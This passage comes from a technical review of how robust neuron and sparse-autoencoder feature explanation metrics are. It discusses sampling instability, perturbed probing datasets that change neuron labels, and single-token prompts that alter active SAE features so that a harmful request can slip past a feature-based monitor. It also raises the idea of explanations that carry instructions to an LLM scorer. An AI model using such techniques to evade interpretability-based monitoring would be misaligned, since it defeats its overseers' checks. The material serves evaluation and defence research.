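Simulation scores changed more than fuzzing scores, though on a wider scale. Simulation is still reliable because its scores differ between features by much more than they changed. Fuzzing scores differ least between features, and they also changed more than detection scores, which use the same scale.

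Coarse scoring probably makes this worse. All the fuzzing scores in the paper's examples are 0.50, 0.55 or 0.60, so a single changed verdict may shift a feature's score by as much as the typical difference between features.

The low scores may come from this version of the task, in which the scorer had to decide whether every marked token was correct in passages that all activated the feature. Neuronpedia's runs use passages that don't activate the feature as negatives, and language models averaged 0.838. The finding is good evidence against this version of fuzzing, but a version that separates features better could be much more stable.

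The high ICCs for simulation and detection may be somewhat inflated, since Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases, on Pythia, the ICC was 0.80 for simulation, 0.87 for detection and 0.33 for fuzzing, so the pattern remained. The texts also stayed the same across paraphrases, so a feature that happened to get easy texts kept that advantage in every version, and the ICC counted it as a lasting difference.

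### Drawing other texts

Drawing new texts removes that advantage, and the ICC for simulation then falls to about zero. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, while the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The texts must have caused most of that variation, because the explanation hardly changed.

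Part of the instability seems to affect all features at once. The mean simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Independent random draws shouldn't shift the average of more than 150 features this much, let alone in the same way for two models. Something in the procedure, perhaps a shared random seed, probably made some draws harder than others. By a rough calculation from the published figures, removing these shifts would raise the ICC only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, so agreement would still be poor.

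The simulation prompt may also contribute. The paper describes a prediction for each token, but with the printed prompt the simulator would give one number per text. If the experiments used that prompt, each correlation is computed from far fewer data points than in OpenAI's method and depends more on which texts are sampled.

The rankings show the same pattern. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten best features under different conditions and divided their overlap by the overlap expected from random choice. For detection under paraphrasing on Pythia, the overlap was 43 times chance, or nine shared features out of ten. For simulation under new draws, it was 0.8 times chance on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus. Someone who uses simulation scores to pick ten features to study or edit could therefore get an almost entirely different ten from another draw.

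Comparisons between types of SAE may also be unreliable. Van der Ben and colleagues attributed at most 2% of the variance on Pythia and 15% on Apertus to the type of SAE, and the rest to the four pipeline choices. They recommend repeating the evaluation over several draws.

### Why corpora can disagree without error

A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret. Rewording an explanation shouldn't change its score, but a feature can behave differently in different kinds of text. For example, a feature for comments in assembly code may have a clear meaning on GitHub and fire only on stray symbols in Wikipedia. A good metric should give it a high score on GitHub and a low score on Wikipedia. The ICC formula includes that difference in σ²_within, along with noise.

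The explanation may also change for good reason. One Pythia feature got explanations about bacteria and disease on three corpora and about computer viruses on GitHub. The feature responds to both, and the simulation scores were 0.69 or higher on all four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues found similar shifts in BERT.

Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation because agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, both general collections of web text. Their evidence for that pair is unclear. They report an overlap of 0.68 times chance for the ten best features on both models, but their table gives 0.68 as the average over all pairs of corpora on Pythia, and 0.97 as the average on Apertus.

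Changing the corpus also means drawing new texts, so scores would differ somewhat even if every feature behaved the same way in every corpus. To separate the two effects, a researcher could score each feature on several samples from each corpus. Differences between samples from the same corpus would measure the noise, and any larger differences between corpora would reflect the feature's behavior.

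## Small input changes that alter a neuron's label

The changes covered so far were either random or chosen by researchers with no stake in the result. Someone who benefits from a particular explanation could choose the changes instead. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) studied this threat for image networks.

The attacker in this scenario is the developer of a biased model. An auditor checks the model for neurons that respond to particular skin colours. The auditor can't collect images for every task, so the developer supplies the probing dataset, which the auditor inspects by eye for tampering. The developer therefore has a reason to alter the images in ways too small to see. The attack changes only the images, not the network or the labelling method. An outsider who intercepts the dataset could do the same thing.

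Srivastava and colleagues tested two labelling methods. Network Dissection gives each neuron the concept with the highest IoU from a fixed list, and they counted any new concept as a changed label. MILAN generates a free-form description of the images that activate the neuron most. For MILAN, they compared the old and new descriptions using a text-similarity score, which is 1 for identical texts, and counted a score of 0.642 or less as a change. They chose this cutoff by judging 500 pairs of descriptions by hand. Some changes that met this cutoff are mild, such as "plants" becoming "green grass", which scored 0.49.

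### Random noise

The first experiments had no attacker. Srivastava and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every probing image for VGG16, a network that classifies scenes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a standard deviation of 0.02 is about 5 of the 255 brightness steps. These are the shares of neurons whose label changed in the last convolutional layer:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection | MILAN |
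|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.03 | 10.4% | 35.9% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

The paper's headline figure, that noise of 0.02 changes the labels of up to 28% of neurons, is for MILAN in this layer. Network Dissection's labels changed for about a fifth as many neurons. One likely reason is that the wording of a free-form description can change even when a method using a fixed list would give the same concept. MILAN also relies on a small set of top images, so replacing a few of them can change the label.

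Labels were more stable in earlier layers. In a second run, noise of 0.05 changed 17.8% of Network Dissection's labels in the last layer, 6.1% three layers earlier and 0.8% three layers before that. The difference between layers was smaller for MILAN, whose old and new descriptions had an average similarity of 0.84 near the input and 0.74 in the last layer.

### Designed changes

For the designed changes, Srivastava and colleagues limited how far any pixel could move and altered less than 10% of the images. That is enough because most concepts appear in less than 5% of the probing dataset. They tried two goals: giving the neuron any other label, and giving it a label chosen in advance. These are the success rates for Network Dissection:

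| Network and layer | Any other label, 2/255 | Any other label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, conv1_2 (early) | 48% | 52% | 5% | 5% |
| VGG16, conv3_3 | 35% | 58% | 14% | 26% |
| VGG16, conv4_3 | 57% | 96% | 30% | 47% |
| VGG16, conv5_3 (last) | 71% | 96% | 49% | 57% |
| ResNet-50, layer 1 (early) | 16% | 76% | 21% | 32% |
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | 29% | 85% | 20% | 43% |
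| ResNet-50, layer 3 | 75% | 99% | 28% | 46% |
| ResNet-50, layer 4 (last) | 79% | 99% | 23% | 32% |

Random noise changes far fewer labels than a designed change of similar size. The most damaging kind of noise in the study, Bernoulli noise, changed 12.5% of the labels in VGG16's last layer at a level of 0.02, or about 5/255. The designed change altered 96% of the labels tested at 4/255, while modifying far fewer images. The percentages imply that the designed test covered only about 50 neurons in that layer, while the noise test covered all 512, but this difference cannot explain such a large gap.

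Changing a neuron's label to a chosen one is much harder than changing it to any other label. Srivastava and colleagues say they produced the chosen label more than half the time in the higher layers, but only one of the eight layers in the table has a success rate above 50%.

Labels for objects, parts, scenes and materials were the easiest to change, with a success rate of 100% on VGG16. Labels for textures and colours were harder to change. This fits the pattern across layers, since early layers mostly respond to such simple properties.

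A high IoU does not rule out a false label. Network Dissection originally labelled one VGG16 neuron "bus", with an IoU of 0.15. After Srivastava and colleagues altered 2,532 of the 63,296 images, by at most 3/255 per pixel, the label became "bed", with a higher IoU of 0.17. The IoU was calculated correctly, because the neuron did fire more on beds in the altered images. An auditor who rescored "bed" on clean images would probably see the problem, but the auditor in this scenario has only the developer's images.

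MILAN was also vulnerable. When 800 of 36,500 images were altered by at most 2/255, the average similarity between the old and new descriptions of ResNet-50 neurons was 0.73 in the first group of layers and 0.41 in the last. On VGG16, attempts to make MILAN produce a chosen description succeeded at most 40% of the time.

Some possible defences helped only a little:

- **Checking the network's accuracy on the probing images.** In the test on the "bus" neuron with MILAN, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points even with the largest changes.
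- **Hiding the concept labels from the attacker.** This lowered the success rate in VGG16's last layer from 96% to 46% at 6/255. The main text gives more than 60% for this case, but the detailed results don't support that figure.
- **Training the network to resist altered images.** In layer 3 of ResNet-50, this lowered the success rate from 75% to 41% at 2/255, but only from 99% to 88% at 6/255.

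These experiments are several years old, and the two labelling methods are older. Newer methods such as CLIP-Dissect also derive labels from a unit's activations on a probing dataset, so they could have the same weakness. However, the success rates for Network Dissection and MILAN may not apply to them.

### Altered concept examples

An earlier attack targeted the examples that define a concept. TCAV, a method from 2018, learns a concept such as "striped" from a few dozen example images and measures how much it matters to a class such as "zebra". Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, point out that people often reuse these examples, so tampering with one small set can distort many later interpretations.

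Altering the "striped" examples by at most 8/255 per pixel lowered the zebra scores in four layers of an image classifier from between 0.66 and 0.90 to between 0.17 and 0.44. Changes designed for one network often worked on another. Gaussian noise lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62 in one layer, but by 0.08 or less in the other three.

The result depends on which images the attacker can alter. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) tested a related method on handwritten digits, altering the test images instead of the concept examples, and found that the explanations were robust.

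An attacker who controls the network can also retrain it. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* that retraining can change the feature visualisations of a network's neurons while its performance stays almost the same.

### One token in a prompt

Someone attacking a language model is more likely to control a prompt than a dataset. If a company monitors its model by checking which SAE features are active, a user could try to write a harmful prompt that activates harmless-looking features. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much changing one token can alter the active features.

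The attacks change which features fire but not the features' explanations, so the explanations of the features that fire no longer describe the text. Each attack replaces one token or adds one at the end, and the reported results average over all possible positions.

Li and colleagues combined two choices. An untargeted attack moves the features away from those of the original text, while a targeted attack moves them towards those of an unrelated text. Each kind can aim at the whole set of active features or at a single feature. For the whole set, they measured the overlap

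overlap = |I(x) ∩ I(x′)| / k

where I(x) is the set of the k most active features on text x, and x′ is the text it is compared with. An overlap of 1 means that the two sets are identical. For a single feature, an attack succeeds if it switches the feature on or off.

The tests covered SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B on four datasets, with 200 pairs of texts for each combination. The pairs included harmful requests matched with harmless questions, and business headlines matched with sports headlines. At the start, the two texts in a pair shared less than 30% of their active features, or less than 35% for Gemma 2 2B.

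In the main results, which used Gemma 2 9B and the harmful requests, targeted attacks nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. Untargeted attacks reduced the overlap with the original text to 20–30%. Attacks on single features succeeded for over 60% of the selected features, and for about 90% when the goal was to switch a feature off. The other models and datasets gave similar results.

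The attacks consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest activations. Li and colleagues think many of these are dead features, which never fire on any text.

GPT-4.1-mini replaced a single word with a synonym, 50 times for each text. These changes show how stable the features are in ordinary use, because they were not chosen for their effect on the SAE.

| What Li and colleagues measured | Synonym | Searched token |
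|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original text's features | 66–73% | 20–30% |
| Selected features switched off | 0% | about 90% |

Single features would have looked perfectly stable in a test based only on synonyms. The whole set of features is less stable, even without an attacker. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) similarly reports that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many active features.

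Some of the change is correct, because changing one token can alter the meaning more than Li and colleagues assume. In one of their examples, "Federated sales decline in August" becomes "Federated defenses decline in August", which is no longer about sales, so some features should change. But an overlap of 61% with a headline about an athlete is still hard to justify.

The results may also depend on how the features were read. The words "The previous sentence is about" were added after each text, and the features were read at the end, where the activations should reflect the meaning of the whole sentence. A monitor that checks every token might be harder to mislead.

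In a separate case study, however, they measured two well-explained features directly at the tokens where those features normally fire. One feature fires on words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In one sentence, replacing the word "several" stopped it from firing on "hurled". On a strict reading like that of Huang and colleagues, the altered sentence is a counterexample to the feature's explanation, because it still contains "hurled" but the feature does not fire.

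### Did the base model change?

Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks change the SAE features without notably affecting the language model's own activations. If so, the SAE would be the weak point. Their evidence comes mainly from linear probes for one broad property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful or a review is positive.

After the attacks, the probes missed this property at most 4.5 percentage points more often, and the rate was unchanged in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Li and colleagues also read the model's own summaries of the texts, which rarely mentioned the new token.

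A probe measures movement in only one direction of activation space, so the activations could move a long way in other directions without affecting it. The SAE computes its features from these same activations, so the features can't change unless the activations do. A small movement can switch off a feature near its threshold, but Li and colleagues don't report how far the activations moved. To explain why untargeted attacks work better in deeper layers, they even suggest that small input changes can cause disproportionate changes in the model's activations.

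The results therefore show only that one broad property of the text remained easy to read from the model while many SAE features changed. Those changes are still a problem for a monitor that relies on the features, and they suggest that a simple probe may be more reliable for detecting a property known in advance.

### How far a measured score can be from the true one

The attacks exploit a score's dependence on the particular inputs used to compute it. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) study this dependence statistically in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They treat the probing dataset as a random sample and ask how far the score on that sample can be from the true score, the score on the whole population of inputs.

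They start from the idea that explaining a neuron resembles machine learning in reverse, because the method searches for a concept that matches a fixed network rather than a network that matches a fixed concept. In both cases, part of the best candidate's score may be due to luck, especially when there are many candidates. Learning theory has tools for bounding that part.

Let s(c) be the true score of concept c and ŝ(c) its score on the probing dataset. With probability at least 1 − δ, every concept in a candidate set C satisfies

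|ŝ(c) − s(c)| ≤ r

For several common metrics, the bound has the form

r = √[ln(2|C| / δ) / (2m)]

Here |C| is the number of candidates and m is the effective number of inputs, which depends on the metric. The concept with the highest measured score then has a true score at most 2r below the best candidate's. Halving r takes four times as many effective inputs.

The size of m makes a large difference. Take 50,000 inputs, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, and a concept that matches the unit exactly. The formulas then give these values of r:

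| Metric | Effective number of inputs (m) | r if the concept is in 10% of inputs | r if it is in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All inputs | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Recall | Inputs that activate the unit | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Precision | Inputs with the concept | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| IoU | Inputs with either or both | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Inverse AUC | γ(1 − γ) × all inputs | 0.03 | 0.33 |

γ is again the concept's frequency. Yan and colleagues treat the concept as the truth, so they use the names recall and precision the other way round, and their AUROC is the inverse AUC in the table.

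For the rare concept, the chosen explanation's true score could be 0.65 below the best one, so the guarantee is very weak. Accuracy has a much tighter bound because it counts all inputs equally, but this also makes it fail the label tests on rare concepts.

Yan and colleagues checked the theory on simulated data. For a unit that is active on 5% of inputs, they drew 1,000 datasets at each size n and recorded the 95th-percentile error. Accuracy had the smallest error, both for a concept present in 5% of inputs and for one present in 0.1%. For the rarer concept, inverse AUC and precision had much larger errors than IoU and recall. In a second simulation with 1,000 candidate concepts, the gap between the chosen concept and the best one shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts.

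They have no formula for correlation or AUPRC, two of the metrics that pass the label tests. In simulations and on ImageNet, the errors of most such metrics also shrank at roughly that rate, but this is not guaranteed.

### How stable a label is

Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap to measure a label's stability. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all. They do this 100 times and label the neuron using each new dataset. If they label it "dog" in 80 runs, that label's estimated probability is 80%. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, reports labels from most to least frequent until they cover at least 95 of the 100 runs.

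The table compares two labelling methods on three image classifiers. It shows the share of runs that gave a neuron its most frequent label and the number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs, both averaged over neurons.

| Network | Network Dissection: top label | Labels for 90% | CLIP-Dissect: top label | Labels for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
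| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

Network Dissection was more stable on the first two networks but much less stable on ConvNeXt, so neither method is always more stable. Many labels that look definite after a single run would change with a slightly different sample. The check takes relatively little extra computing time because the network has to process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 runs added about 30% to the computing time.

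Yan and colleagues also guarantee that the reported set contains the correct label, assuming that this label is among the candidates and its true score exceeds every other candidate's by some margin Δ. The set can miss the correct label only if at least 95 of the 100 runs pick a wrong one. If each run does so with probability at most p, this is very unlikely unless p is close to 1. The formula printed in the theorem sums over a different range, and its guarantee gets weaker as the set covers more runs, which must be a mistake.

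A more serious problem is that the argument relies on the runs being independent, but all 100 samples come from one original dataset. If that dataset is unrepresentative, every run can produce the same error.

Switching datasets can therefore change labels more than the bootstrap suggests. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared the Network Dissection labels from two ordinary image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 neurons that responded strongly, 69 got very different labels. Only 7 of these 69 matched the concepts in both labels well, so few of the changes can be explained by neurons having several meanings.

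### Random samples and chosen data

Yan and colleagues assume that each probing image is an independent random draw from the population of interest. An attacker who alters some of the images breaks this assumption. If 4% of the images are altered, as in the "bus" example, collecting ten times as many images with the same share altered reduces the random error but not the distortion caused by the alterations.

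The bootstrap wouldn't reveal the attack either. Each new sample would also contain about 4% altered images, so "bed" could be the top label in nearly every run. The wrong label would then look very stable.

A guarantee against an attacker has to cover every allowed change, including the most harmful one. Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a guarantee. It runs a method on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If this answer wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that

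g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R

where g is the smoothed method, δ is now the change to the input x, ‖δ‖₂ is its overall size and R is the certified radius. The noise is random, but the theorem extends the result to changes that an attacker chooses. The noise tests by Srivastava and colleagues have no such theorem behind them. MetaQuantus, whose "adversary" is strong random noise, doesn't have one either.

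Researchers have applied smoothing to other kinds of explanation. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies individual pixels of saliency maps. *Certified Circuits* (2026) is closer to the dataset attacks, because its guarantee covers any limited edit to the set of example images for a concept. But it certifies which components belong to a circuit (the part of a network that handles the concept) rather than a neuron's label.

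Building concepts into a network doesn't reliably make them more robust. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) used smoothing to compare a concept bottleneck model with an ordinary ResNet on bird photos. When the test flipped individual concepts, the bottleneck model's certified radius was about the same as the ResNet's or smaller. When the test added noise to the networks' internal activations, the ResNet generally had the larger radius.

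## Using sanity checks to measure resistance to attack

The missing and extra labels tests simulate honest mistakes rather than attacks. Oikarinen and colleagues call passing them a necessary but not sufficient condition for a reliable metric. What the results imply about resistance to attack depends on what the attacker wants to change.

| Target | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
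| The label | The probing inputs, so that the labelling method outputs another concept | Altered images turn "bus" into "bed" |
| The explanation text | The wording, so that a wrong or vague explanation scores well | "Dog" for a unit that fires only on beagles |
| The metric's score | The sample or the settings, so that the same explanation gets a different number | Reporting only the best of five samples |

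These attacks need different defences. In the "bus" example, the auditor needed different images rather than a better metric. The label tests keep the unit and the inputs fixed and change only which inputs the explanation covers, so they are most relevant to attacks on the explanation text.

### The average change and the worst change

Let c be the concept vector of a correct explanation, and let B be a set of damaged versions of it. A sanity check draws some c′ from B at random and estimates the average change in the score. An attacker looks for the largest change, and

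max over B of [s(a, c′) − s(a, c)] ≥ average over B of [s(a, c′) − s(a, c)]

because the largest value in a set is never below the average. If damaging the labels leaves the score unchanged on average, at least one damaged version scores as high as the correct explanation. A failed check therefore tells an attacker where to look. But if the score falls by 0.3 on average, some damaged version may still not lower it at all. A pass on random changes sets no limit on the worst change.

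Hedström and colleagues' test of "reactivity to adversary" has the same limitation, since its disruptive changes are random.

### What a failed check gives away

Suppose 100 of 100,000 images show beagles, and a unit fires on exactly those 100. An explanation that covers the beagles and 10,000 other images is 101 times too broad. This mistake is realistic because more than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so labeling the unit "dog" would be an error of about this size.

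The closed-form formulas for the extra labels test give the scores for this explanation when r, the number of labels added per original label, is 100. The opposite error is an explanation that covers only one of the 100 beagles. Oikarinen and colleagues published the formulas but not these two examples, so the numbers in the table are new calculations.

| Metric | 101 times too broad | 100 times too narrow |
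|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| IoU | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Anyone can get a high recall by writing a broader explanation, or a high precision by writing a narrower one, without running a search or having access to the network. Accuracy is even easier to inflate. An explanation that matches no images gets 0.999, because the unit is inactive on 99.9% of the images.

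The same formulas show how much room each metric leaves. Suppose an evaluator accepts any explanation that scores at least 0.9. For a unit that matches its concept perfectly, this is how many times too broad an explanation can be and still pass:

| Metric | Concept in 0.1% of inputs | Concept in 0.01% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1,000 (every input) | 10,000 (every input) |
| Balanced accuracy | about 200 | about 2,000 |
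| Accuracy | 101 | 1,001 |
| F1 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| IoU | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Balanced accuracy and accuracy leave an attacker more room as the concept gets rarer, which is a problem for SAE features. F1 and IoU leave little room at any concept frequency, but few real explanations would reach the 0.9 cutoff on these two metrics.

### Removing concepts, adding them, or both

Researchers who study attacks already have names for these errors. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, defined three attacks on networks that explain each prediction with a list of concepts. All three aim to leave the prediction unchanged. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the same classification in *Factor Graph-Based Interpretable Neural Networks*.

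| Attack | Aim | Closest label test |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Remove relevant concepts from the explanation | Missing labels |
| Introduction | Add irrelevant concepts to it | Extra labels |
| Confounding | Do both at once | None |

The label tests only loosely resemble these attacks. The attacks alter an image so that the network assigns different concepts to it, while the label tests alter the concept labels across a whole dataset. An attacker also searches for the most effective change.

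Neither label test covers confounding. Suppose an explanation for the beagle unit misses 50 of the 100 beagles and includes 50 cats. Recall, precision and F1 all fall to 0.5, but accuracy stays at 0.999. Recall and precision are each insensitive to one kind of error, so combining both errors makes the explanation easier to detect with either metric. An attacker who knows the evaluator uses recall would only add concepts, and one who knows the evaluator uses precision would only remove them.

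### What a pass leaves open

For the beagle unit, the closed forms already give the worst-case score. Its activations are all zeros and ones, so every explanation with the same number of extra images gets the same score, no matter which images they are. Real units activate with varying strength, which an attacker can exploit when choosing the extra images.

Suppose a unit fires at strength 1 on 100 dogs, at 0.2 on 100 wolves and at 0 on everything else in a dataset of 100,000 images. The unit's activations have a correlation of 0.98 with the label "dog". Doubling the number of positive labels at random lowers this to 0.69, but broadening "dog" to "dog or wolf" lowers it only to 0.83, which is about half the drop. A careful attacker would choose the extra concept to keep this drop small.

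Changing the inputs can do far more damage. Suppose another unit fires at strength 1 on 100 dogs and nowhere else, so that "dog" has a correlation of 1. An attacker adds a single image without a dog that activates the unit at strength h. The correlation of "dog" becomes approximately

√[100 / (100 + h²)]

With h at 10, the score for "dog" falls to 0.71, about the same drop as when the extra labels test doubles the labels. With h at 100, it falls to 0.10, while an explanation that describes only the added image would score 0.995. If every activation above zero counts as active, F1 for "dog" falls only to 0.995 for both values of h.

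Pearson correlation had the best results on the label tests, but an extreme activation on one input in 100,000 can ruin its score. The label tests couldn't reveal this because they never change the activations. Extreme values do occur in language models, though an attacker may not be able to make an ordinary neuron in an image model activate at 100 times its usual level. In Chen's work on GPT-2, leaving out the start marker produced falsely high SAE activations. Using ranks instead of raw activations would limit the effect of extreme values, but rank (Spearman) correlation fails both label tests. Capping activations at a fixed level might work better, but the evaluator would have to choose the level.

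Both label tests also start with an explanation that fits the unit, whereas an attacker usually starts with one that doesn't. When the explanation doesn't fit, adding random labels can raise even the F1 score.

Finally, the tests treat the concept labels as known. In most evaluations of language models, a second model produces these labels by reading the explanation. An attacker then only needs to find wording that leads this model to the right predictions, regardless of what the wording would mean to a person. In principle, an explanation could even contain instructions to the scoring model. Changing the metric's formula would not prevent this, because the problem is in the labels.

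### Choosing the best of many candidates

A metric's bias can cause harm even without an attacker. Many methods score a list of candidate concepts and keep the best, so if the metric favours broad explanations, these methods select them.

Suppose a unit fires on 100 of 100,000 images, but matches a concept less closely than before. "Beagle" applies to 70 of those images and 30 others, while "dog" applies to 95 of them and 9,905 others.

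| Metric | "Beagle" | "Dog" | Chosen explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.95 | "Dog" |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.93 | "Dog" |
| Pearson correlation | 0.70 | 0.09 | "Beagle" |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.02 | "Beagle" |

No one in this example is trying to produce a misleading result. Recall would score the two explanations equally if the unit were perfect, but real units are imperfect, so the broad explanation scores higher.

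More data doesn't solve this problem. Yan and colleagues' guarantee limits how far the chosen concept's true score can be below the best candidate's, and the limit tightens as the dataset grows. But the true score is the same metric computed on all possible inputs, and the best candidate is the one with the highest true score, so the guarantee covers sampling error but not bias in the metric. If the metric is balanced accuracy, a larger dataset only makes it more certain that the method will choose "dog".

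When there are many candidates, a wrong explanation can also score well by chance. If the AUCs of the random class names in CoSy's check were roughly normal and independent, about 3% of wrong explanations would score above 0.9, and someone who tried 100 of them would have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one. A correct explanation would usually still score higher. But if no candidate described a hidden unit well, a wrong explanation that scored well by chance would rank first and look convincing.

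Scoring the top-scoring explanation again on new inputs removes most of the sampling luck, but not the metric's bias. To detect that bias, the evaluator needs a second metric with different weaknesses. When a method picks explanations by AUC, the evaluator should therefore also report F1 or correlation.

### Choosing the settings

An evaluator can also search over the settings of the metric. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treat this as an adversarial attack on the evaluation. They studied faithfulness metrics for saliency maps. These metrics replace the pixels that a map rates highest and measure how quickly the prediction falls. The evaluator chooses how many pixels to replace at a time, what to replace them with and how to summarise the results. Published papers differ on all three choices, so an attacker can pick the settings that help and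 still cite a precedent.

With higher scores counting as better, the simplest version of the attack is

maximise F(e; a) over a in A

Here e is the explanation, a is a setting, and A, the attacker's budget, is the set of settings that other researchers would accept. In a second version, the attacker makes one method look better than its rivals by maximising that method's score minus the sum of the rivals' scores.

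Changing one setting on the handwritten digits of MNIST reversed part of the ranking. In this table, lower scores are better:

| Saliency method | Pixels replaced by uniform noise | Pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first when the method of replacing pixels changes, although both methods are common. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) draws on this work when it warns that explanation metrics can be manipulated intentionally or unintentionally; the scores look the same in both cases.

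Wickstrøm and colleagues note that metrics with fewer settings are harder to manipulate. Among metrics for neuron explanations, correlation on the whole dataset has this advantage because it needs no activation cutoff.

An evaluator can also influence the score by choosing the texts. In van der Ben and colleagues' tests on Pythia, the simulation score averaged 0.19 over five random draws, but the best draw gave 0.52. Someone who reported only the best draw could mislead readers even while describing the procedure truthfully.

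As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks the methods across many settings. This makes it harder to gain from a single unusual setting, but someone still has to choose the settings, and that person could be biased.

### A proposed benchmark for metrics

Two searches of arXiv found no benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that directly attacks metrics for neuron explanations. In the nearest work, Wickstrøm and colleagues attack the score of a metric for saliency maps. Li and colleagues study SAE robustness, but they attack the features that fire rather than the scores of explanations.

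The proposed design below combines these parts. It would use units with a known function, so the correct explanation is not in dispute, and would specify for each attack what the attacker may change and how many times they may try.

| What the attacker may change | Example budget | What a good score should do |
|---|---|---|
| The wording, keeping the meaning | 1,000 rewordings | Stay the same |
| The explanation's meaning | 1,000 wrong explanations | Fall |
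| The probing inputs | 1% of the dataset | Stay the same for a correct explanation |
| The sample and settings | 20 published choices | Stay roughly the same |

Li and colleagues define robustness in two directions: similar inputs shouldn't produce very different features, and very different inputs shouldn't produce similar ones. The same idea gives two measures for a metric. Let e be the correct explanation, e′ another explanation and d the difference in meaning between them:

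instability = max |s(e′) − s(e)| over all e′ with d(e, e′) ≤ ε

exploitability = max [s(e′) − s(e)] over all e′ with d(e, e′) ≥ δ

The limits ε and δ define "nearly the same" and "clearly different". Instability should be close to zero. Exploitability should be well below zero, because a clearly wrong explanation should score much lower than the correct one.

The main difficulty is measuring d. Li and colleagues count how many tokens differ, which would work poorly for explanations because replacing "minor" with "major" changes one word but reverses the meaning. A better measure is 1 minus the IoU of the two concept vectors, with trusted labels for both. For "beagle" and the explanation that is 101 times too broad, d is 0.99. Considering only this wrong explanation gives lower bounds on exploitability of 0 for recall, −0.05 for balanced accuracy and −0.98 for F1.

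The benchmark should report the worst case beside the average. The worst case depends on how many attacks are tried, so it should be reported for several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods for explanations, notes that studies of attacks report either the size of the change or the share of attacks that pass a threshold. Reporting both would be safer, because the success rate can change a lot with the threshold, as the accuracy results did in the extra labels test.

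Several baselines would make the results easier to interpret:

- **Random search.** If the best of 1,000 random changes does as much damage as a designed attack, the metric is weak and the attack adds little.
- **Explanation-free rules.** As Chen recommends, each result should stand beside the best score that any such rule gets on the same items.
- **Shuffled explanations.** With another feature's explanation, a scorer should do no better than the best explanation-free rule.
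- **A constant metric.** It would get zero on both measures, which is ideal for instability and bad for exploitability.

The test items matter as much as the attacks. If an explanation covers twice as many inputs as it should and the concept appears in 0.1% of inputs, 50 random negatives have about a 5% chance of containing an input that exposes the error. A pipeline in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 harder negatives per feature, taken from texts where the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction fires. These are much more likely than random negatives to include near misses. They are still chosen by a fixed rule rather than by searching for the scorer's mistakes, so they fall somewhere between a random test and an attack.

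The same pipeline uses separate articles for writing and testing explanations, and has two language models test each other's explanations. A benchmark could use this setup to check whether wording that misleads one scoring model also misleads the other. If it does, changing the scorer offers little defence.

The cost seems manageable. Based on Paulo and colleagues' estimate for detection scoring, trying 1,000 explanations on each of 100 units might cost about $600, not including writing the explanations. Trusted labels would probably cost more, unless the benchmark used a dataset that already had them.

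### Honest mistakes in current use

One could reasonably object that this effort would be better directed at honest mistakes. Li and colleagues use a distinction from Bordt and colleagues (2022) between cooperative settings, where the people who provide and use explanations want the same thing, and adversarial settings, where their goals conflict. Much current work looks cooperative, because researchers explain units to understand a network and gain little from fooling themselves.

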